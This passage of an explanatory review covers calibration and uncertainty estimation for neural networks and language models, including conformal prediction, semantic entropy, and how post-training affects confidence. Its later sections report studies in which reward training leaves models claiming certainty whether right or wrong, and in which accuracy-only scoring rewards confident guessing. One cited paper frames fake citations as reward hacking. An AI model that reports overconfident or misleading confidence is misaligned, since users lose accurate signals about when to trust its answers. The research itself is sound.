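Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of these methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They distorted pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested models on newsgroup posts, clicks on advertisements and bacterial DNA. Their ensembles had ten networks, although five gave most of the benefit. The table shows expected calibration error across the distorted pictures. The upper quartile is the error that three quarters of the distortions did not exceed.

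| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

All the methods got worse as the distortion increased, but ensembles were the most robust on images. Good calibration on ordinary test cases usually did not carry over to shifted ones. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the network's median error from 0.097 to 0.113, and using an ensemble did not lower it either (0.100).

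The DNA test was the hardest. The models were trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria and were tested on 60 others as well. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Later studies mostly agree that ensembles do well, but they report worse results for dropout. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found deep ensembles best on severely distorted CIFAR-10 pictures and at detecting unfamiliar ones. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell from 93.6% on ordinary pictures to 57.8% on the distorted ones, and calibration error rose from 0.021 to 0.251. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), which started from large pretrained models, dropout often gave lower accuracy than a single network without it. Ensembles take more computation to train, however, and the survey *Uncertainty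 quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes much of their apparent advantage to this. Ovadia and colleagues had tested one version of this explanation by doubling the width of single networks, which did not help under medium or heavy distortion.

Temperature scaling can still fail on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on images of the Earth's surface with artificial cloud added. For one model under heavy cloud, calibration error was essentially the same with temperature scaling (0.403) as without it (0.400). Engineers had chosen the temperature using clear images, so it did not account for cloud. Replacing the model's last stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence.

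### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee where the other methods offer only a track record. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers, or a range of values, that contains the truth at a rate the user chooses. The method works with any model, including a bad one. With an error target of 10% and 99 calibration cases, the steps are:

1. Train the model, keeping the 99 labelled cases out of training.
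2. Score how badly the model did on each of the 99. For a numerical estimate, the score can be the distance between the estimate and the truth. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability of the right label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

If a model predicts the length of hospital stays and the cut-off is 3 days, a prediction of 7 days becomes a range of 4 to 10 days. If a classifier's cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

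With the 90th score as the cut-off, the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases, including the new one, is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and it is within the cut-off if it ranks among the lowest 90. A poor model still meets the 90% target, but its sets are large.

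Like calibration, the guarantee holds on average over all cases, so the sets can miss the truth more often in some groups than in others. It also depends entirely on exchangeability, which engineers can violate without noticing.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) uses data on jet engine wear to show how the choice of calibration cases affects the reliability of predicted ranges. When the calibration cases came from separate engines, the ranges contained the truth 96% of the time on new engines, against a target of 95%. Choosing the cases at random put measurements from the same engine in both training and calibration. The calibration errors were then misleadingly small, and the ranges contained the truth only 90% of the time.

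Under distribution shift, the argument about ranks fails because the new case is no longer equally likely to take every rank. If the new cases are harder than the calibration cases, most of their scores will be near the top, above the cut-off. No cut-off helps with the aeroplane, because the set can only contain the labels "cat" and "dog".

### When conditions change

In a preprint from October 2026, Lawal and colleagues measured how much less reliable estimates become on unfamiliar cases. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, aiming for ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. When the shift from the training data was mild, the new cases came mostly from one end of the scale but still overlapped the training cases. When it was severe, every new case in five of the datasets lay beyond the training range, such as concrete older than any specimen in training. For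 the other two datasets, the severe shift was a new engine fault in one and an air-quality sensor's first winter in the other. The table shows coverage, meaning how often the range contained the true value.

| | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Conformal prediction, standard | 96% | 89% | 48% |
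| Conformal prediction with a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, cases answered | 96% | 95% | 88% |

The standard conformal method was reliable without shift, but under severe shift its ranges missed the true value more than half the time. In one dataset, for example, the models learned to predict the heating needs of buildings with windows up to a certain size, and were then tested on buildings with larger windows. The conformal method was based on decision trees, which output a constant value beyond the training range, so its predictions stayed the same while the true heating needs rose. Calibration had set the width of the ranges but did not correct their position, so they contained the true value only 3% of the time.

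The Gaussian process did better because its ranges widen as inputs get further from the training data, but the width depends on settings that the training data can't determine. On a ship-turbine dataset, one setting produced ranges twice as wide as the spread of true values. These ranges always contained the true value but were too wide to be useful.

Weighted conformal prediction is the main correction when the mix of cases changes in a known way. It weights each calibration case by how much more or less common such cases have become. If children made up 10% of the calibration cases but make up 50% of new patients, each child counts five times and each adult about 0.56 times. The guarantee then holds again if the weights are right, the calibration cases include every kind of new case, and the link between inputs and answers has not changed.

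When the calibration cases provide too little information about a new case, the method returns an infinitely wide range, which amounts to abstaining. Under severe shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% where the new cases lay outside the training range. Lawal and colleagues consider this the appropriate response, which seems right. On the concrete data, however, the method still answered 3% of cases, and its ranges contained the truth for only 67% of those. It was also overcautious on small datasets, abstaining on 76% of cases in one of them under mild shift. Exact weights did not fix this, because the cause was a shortage of relevant calibration cases.

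Adaptive versions instead adjust the working error target after each outcome. A miss lowers the target, which makes the next range wider, and a success raises it slightly. With a goal of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance only when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run rate comes out right even if conditions keep changing. Misses can still come in a run just after a sudden change. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction, so it is much better suited to forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand than to a diagnosis that takes a year to confirm.

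### How far this answers the critics

The results support Cummings's claim that neural networks struggle when the world does not match their training data. Accuracy fell under nearly every severe shift, and confidence did not fall enough to match. But the results contradict the stronger view that the models cannot notice an unfamiliar world at all. Even the uncorrected network of 2018 was usually less confident about house numbers than about familiar pictures. Under severe shift in the 2026 tests, the ensembles' ranges were still wider where their errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. The ensembles kept much of their discrimination but lost their calibration because the ranges were too narrow.

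Labelled cases from the new conditions would make it easy to restore lost calibration, but engineers lack them at the start. Lawal and colleagues found that tuning a method on the original data improved its results under mild shift. Under severe shift, gains on the original data had almost no correlation (0.04) with results on the new data. The most successful method, weighted conformal prediction, compared a whole batch of new inputs with the training inputs before answering any of them. A single model given a single unfamiliar case could not make that comparison.

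Some changes cannot be detected from the inputs. If a sensor ages so that the same reading now corresponds to more carbon monoxide, neither a model nor a person can detect this from the readings alone. Someone has to check the sensor against a reference instrument.

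## How language models report their own confidence

An image classifier gives a probability to every label on a fixed list, but a language model writes free text, so researchers need other ways to get a confidence from it. They can use the probabilities the model computes while writing, ask the model how sure it is, compare several of its answers, or train a second program on its internal calculations. These methods can give very different confidences for the same answer.

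### Token probabilities

At every step, a language model takes in the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The simplest measure of confidence combines the probabilities of the tokens in the finished response. Multiplying them makes long responses look doubtful, since a hundred tokens at 98% each multiply to only 13%. Researchers therefore usually take the geometric mean of the n probabilities:

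confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.71.

Using the probability a model assigns to its answer as a measure of confidence needs no extra computation, but it measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the answer is right. A model may give "Paris" and "It's Paris" similar probabilities, so neither looks certain even though both give the same answer. After a chain of reasoning, a wrong answer can look certain, because once the model has written down a wrong calculation, the wrong total that follows from it is highly predictable.

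Outsiders can't always use the method either. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) notes that many companies offer their models only through interfaces that restrict access to the internal workings.

### Asking whether an answer is true

A researcher can also show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives the example of 952 − 55. After the model answers 897, the researcher adds "True/false:" and looks up the probability of "True" as the next token. The usual formula, known as P(True), compares it with the probability of "False":

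P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The answer's exact wording should matter less than in the token method, because the prompt is about whether the answer is true.

The method's name comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the starting point for much of the later research. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

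Kadavath and colleagues had the models write their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, and calculated P(True) for each answer. Judging these answers was harder, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones, and it was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. It improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the question. Most of these models were trained only to predict text, and the later training that turns such models into chatbots can distort P(True).

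### Classifiers trained on activations

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations from questions the model has already answered, with each answer marked right or wrong. The probe can then use the activations from a new question to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

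Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar add-on to estimate the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". The add-on needs only the question, so it can flag likely errors before the model writes anything. After training on trivia alone, it could partly predict which mathematics and programming questions the model would get right, but its percentages were poorly calibrated on those questions. P(IK) rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer or, for a mathematics problem, a useful hint.

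Probes can also check individual steps of a calculation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe flagged 200 steps in a model's solutions to word problems, and 178 of them were wrong, so the model contained information about which steps were probably wrong. But when the researchers asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

### Percentages and hedging words

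Users can ask a model to include a confidence percentage from 0 to 100 in its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number in the same way as any other word, so "90%" may not match its token probabilities or its accuracy.

Words such as "probably" and "I think" also express confidence, but researchers have to turn them into numbers before testing them. Usually a second language model, the judge, reads the response and scores how certain it sounds. There is no agreed conversion. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests 0.3 as a possible score for "I am not very sure". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave their judge an example in which an answer starting "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scored 0.6.

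### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers match. Because models select tokens randomly, a model without a settled answer tends to give different ones. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct answer, "KRAS G12C", and sometimes the incorrect "KRAS G12D".

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can check. Counting different sentences instead would exaggerate the disagreement, because one answer can have many wordings.

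Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, wording its answer differently each time:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to a semantic entropy of about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the entropy would have been 0. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits in both cases, so they would look the same. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole. Researchers can measure confidence in one particular answer by the share of samples that agree with it, which is 60% for Canberra.

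Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on six models and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and mathematics. With ten samples per question, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a probe on the activations. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

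P(True) did worse than counting meanings in this test, even though its prompt included worked examples and alternative answers from the same model. The gap may have narrowed since then, because P(True) seemed to improve with model size and the largest model tested had only 70 billion parameters.

Farquhar and colleagues also applied semantic entropy to longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. If the new answers disagreed with each other or with the original claim, the claim was probably false. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were likely to be true.

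Grouping by meaning can go wrong. In one case the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't catch mistakes a model makes consistently. If all ten answers had been Sydney, the entropy would also have been 0. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) and called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous.

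Sampling ten answers also takes roughly ten times the computation of one. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes semantic entropy probes, a method from Oxford that needs less computation because it estimates the entropy from the model's activations instead of from repeated answers.

### A comparison of 80 models

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites some research that found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, and other research that found the reverse. Tao and colleagues later ran a much larger comparison, testing 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. Each model gave a short explanation, an answer and a confidence percentage, and was told to hedge if unsure. The researchers removed the percentage before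 a judge scored the hedging.

On average, hedging words did best, with calibration error and AUC each about 10% better than the next-best method. But results differed greatly between models, as the table shows for five of them. Dashes mark models for which the study has no token-probability results.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error: tokens | Calibration error: percentage | Calibration error: hedging | AUC: tokens | AUC: percentage | AUC: hedging |
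|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 84.6% | – | 0.055 | 0.094 | – | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | – | 0.119 | 0.118 | – | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 |

For the four stronger models, percentages separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as hedging did. Hedging had a large advantage only for Llama 3.1 8B, and Tao and colleagues found a reason to distrust that advantage in small models, which often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of doubt. The judge tended to score these responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so its scores partly reflected bad responses instead of expressed doubt. The researchers also dropped an average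 of 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence.

Larger models generally had better calibration and higher AUC, except that small models' AUC for hedging was inflated in this way. Models that wrote out longer reasoning before answering were also better calibrated. Across all 80 models, AUC was more than 10% higher on mathematics, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology. Calibration only weakly predicted discrimination, and for hedging the two were almost uncorrelated.

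In a smaller test on the Qwen3 family, Tao and colleagues compared these signals with agreement among repeated answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement was clearly the best method tested, with a calibration error of 0.082 and an AUC of 0.817. Among the signals taken from a single response, token probabilities had the lowest calibration error, at 0.149, and hedging had the highest AUC, at 0.705. The smallest models gained less from repetition.

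### Confidence in mathematical answers

Token probabilities can be better calibrated when they are calculated over the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports this for mathematical problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), which has a nearly identical abstract, gives detailed results for five open models on three sets of word problems. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower calibration error than averaging over the final answer. The table shows calibration errors for two models on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and on the harder GSMHard.

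| | Accuracy | Whole response | Final answer | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

Qwen's confidence in its final answers was almost exactly 100% nearly every time, whether they were right or wrong, so its calibration error matched its error rate. It got 4.2% of the GSM8K problems wrong and had a calibration error of 0.042. On GSMHard, it got 19.0% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.190. Its calibration error was low on GSM8K because the questions were easy for it, rather than because its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

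The signal of whether a response is correct is faint at any one point but accumulates over the whole response. Ma and colleagues tracked the average token probability through Llama's solutions and found that it tended to rise in those that ended correctly and fall in those that did not, though no single token marked the error.

A version of Monte Carlo dropout did best on the hard problems. Ma and colleagues kept each written response fixed and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens changed between runs. But they tuned the dropout rate separately for each model and problem set, which may explain part of the method's advantage.

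As with image classifiers, engineers can correct the percentages using answers they have already marked, and 50 examples were often enough to help considerably. One method, isotonic regression, maps each confidence to the accuracy observed at that level without reversing their order. It cut Llama's final-answer calibration error on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. However, these corrections did not transfer reliably. Applying a correction fitted to a smaller Qwen model raised Llama's calibration error on GSM8K by 0.458.

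Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and models released in 2026 may give different results. Results varied within each study, which is a good reason to test new models separately.

### Whether models have inside knowledge

Models' confidence signals, which researchers often call self-knowledge, might only reflect what the models have learned about which questions are hard. A quiz player can similarly guess that most people will miss a question about an obscure protein without knowing anything about those people. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility about P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, and tested it with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests a small amount of self-knowledge.

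*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the questions alone, which ones each model would answer correctly. Each model predicted the other's results about as well as its own. Llama predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

These percentages are close to what a predictor would score by forecasting success every time, since Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. The result gives no sign of an advantage from self-prediction, but neither model clearly beat a constant guess on this task.

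When the models also saw the answers, Qwen judged both sets better than Llama did, including the set Llama had written. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly.

Records of past performance also helped predict whether a model would answer correctly. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the marked answers of eight models, including its own, and compared it with versions trained on only one model's answers. The general version predicted Gemma 3 27B's successes with an AUC of 0.865, against 0.811 for the version trained on Gemma's answers alone. The general version was also trained on more examples, which may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that much of what predicts one model's errors also predicts those of others.

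Language models can be worse at correcting errors in their own output than the same errors from an outside source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared the two correction rates and found an average shortfall of 64.5%, which the paper calls a blind spot. In these cases the models had the knowledge to find the error but did not apply it to their own text.

A model can still contain information about its own errors. Token probabilities and repeated answers come from the model itself, and probes can find signs of error in its activations. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that such information can exist inside a model and even affect its behaviour without being available when the model assesses itself. It also cites a 2025 finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only on simple tasks.

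The term "self-assessment" overstates what a model does when it states a percentage, because most of its success could come from knowledge of the subject and an ability to recognise hard questions. This distinction matters less for Cummings's claim that models cannot work out whether their estimates are good enough, because a warning is useful whatever its source. But the better signals of reliability often require engineers to sample answers repeatedly, train probes or mark past answers, and a chatbot's user normally sees only the text.

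### What readers infer

Readers may misjudge an answer even when the model's confidence is accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured two gaps between readers and models. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each tells right answers from wrong ones.

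People generally overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. This suggests that at least part of the problem is that the default explanations don't convey that confidence to readers, and better wording can help.

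Readers and models may attach different probabilities to the same hedging word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do, but assign them different values. If a model uses "likely" for a 60% chance and a patient understands it as 80%, the patient will be overconfident even if the model uses the word consistently. A percentage avoids this misunderstanding, provided someone has checked that the model's percentages match its accuracy.

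## How training changes a model's confidence

Chatbots go through at least two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, engineers turn the base model into an assistant using example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or problems whose answers a computer can check. Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities, but post-training often makes their calibration much worse.

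### Calibration from predicting text

Pretraining minimizes the logarithmic error on each next token, and this error is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a phrase continues with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30% of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 90% has an average error of −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76. At 70%, the average error falls to 0.61, the lowest possible value, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency.

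*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole responses. It considers all the responses to which a model assigns a probability above some cut-off. If the model produces these responses, taken together, more often than they occur in the training text, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the error, so training can still improve the model. When rescaling doesn't help, the two frequencies match. This is a weak form of calibration because it covers only one cut-off.

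*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, are calibrated over the meanings of their answers as well as the wording, although calibrated wording doesn't guarantee this. When 60% of a base model's sampled answers to a question mean the same thing, that answer is right about 60% of the time. The study's theory is that models are calibrated in this way when they can in effect predict, before they start writing, how their answers will divide between meanings. Step-by-step reasoning can break the calibration, because the answer may depend on work the model has not done yet.

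OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, before and after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The base model was well calibrated, but the post-trained model was noticeably less so. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many newer models.

### Training on preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the second model rates highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the comparisons without a second model. Neither method checks the language model's probabilities against how often its answers are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often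 prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get higher ratings by sounding surer.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version trained on example conversations, both trained with the logarithmic error, were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through DPO. This comparison is useful because the three models share most of their training.

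The damage is often repairable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a Llama model after DPO. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.113, and further training designed for calibration reduced it to 0.024. Training on calibration error alone brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

A base model's confidence can also help correct a chatbot's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small pretrained model, to reduce GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

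### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. Developers train them mostly on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that an event happened in 1912 and a 40% chance that it happened in 1913. A model that answers in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but one that always answers 1912 gets 0.6. Training on this reward therefore encourages the model to give the likelier answer every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that in practice this training can concentrate most of a model's probability on single outputs. That undermines semantic entropy as a measure of uncertainty, because it depends on the model's answers varying when the model is uncertain. In this example, semantic entropy would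 fall from 0.97 bits to 0, although the date is no more certain.

The reward also doesn't depend on any percentage the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed the effect of this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but afterwards the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37 (equal to the share of wrong answers), exactly the figures that a model would produce if it claimed to be certain every time.

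The calibration error had been even higher before training, at 0.53, and fell only because more of the answers were right. On six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After training, the probabilities of the answer tokens still gave some indication of which answers were wrong, separating right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA with an AUC of 0.72.

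Later papers that report similar overconfidence after this kind of training include *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

### Why guessing pays

Even if pretraining calibrated a model perfectly, the model would still write falsehoods. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a base model can sensibly spread its probability over 365 dates, but the date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

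In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue that a calibrated base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen exactly once indicates how many remain unseen.

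"Calibrated" here means that the model writes a statement roughly as often as it occurs in the training text. A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration and answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore argues that hallucinations are not inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not taught models to do this because the field's tests penalize it. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining, meaning declining to answer, still scores 0. With a chance p of being right:

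expected score for answering = p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) = t, which gives L = t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
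| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues extend it by proposing that test writers state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes, and that they do this in the field's main tests instead of in separate tests for hallucination. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could score that response below an answer containing factual errors.

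### How often models decline to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in Nature in April 2026. They tested six models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows the results without any stated penalty. For the last four models, the wrong and declined shares are approximations derived from the published scores.

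| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

GPT-5-mini ranks below o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered almost everything, and its accuracy rose to only 21.8%. Roughly 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it originally gave. This is evidence against the strong claim that models cannot tell when their estimates are unreliable.

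The four larger models declined more often as the stated penalty for mistakes rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they were inconsistent. On the ordinary test, this simple check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also reduced its accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

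These results show no steady trend towards abstention. GPT-5-mini declined far more often than the older o4-mini, but the full GPT-5 rarely declined, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never did. For later models, an undated table on the website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, another knowledge test, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates appear to be shares of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, since GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of all questions correctly. The figures are second-hand, but if they are right, models from different developers differ greatly in how often they abstain rather than answer wrongly.

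Some developers have started to count wrong answers separately. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's tests. This score subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has a more than 50% chance of being right.

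### Objections to the incentive argument

The mathematics shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they caused today's models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two experimentally. Developers can also resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution gave it lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini.

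The explanation based on rare facts doesn't cover invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on websites, in CVs and in other articles, so the theory gives little reason to expect errors about them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

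Stated penalties may not help with ordinary questions either. Users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. The scoring also treats every mistake as equally serious and doesn't account for hedged answers such as "probably 1912". Stated penalties are still an improvement on plain accuracy, but a model that does well with them also needs testing on questions that don't mention a penalty.

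### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also change the training reward itself. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, with each answer. They rewarded correctness minus the squared error of that confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is:

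p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

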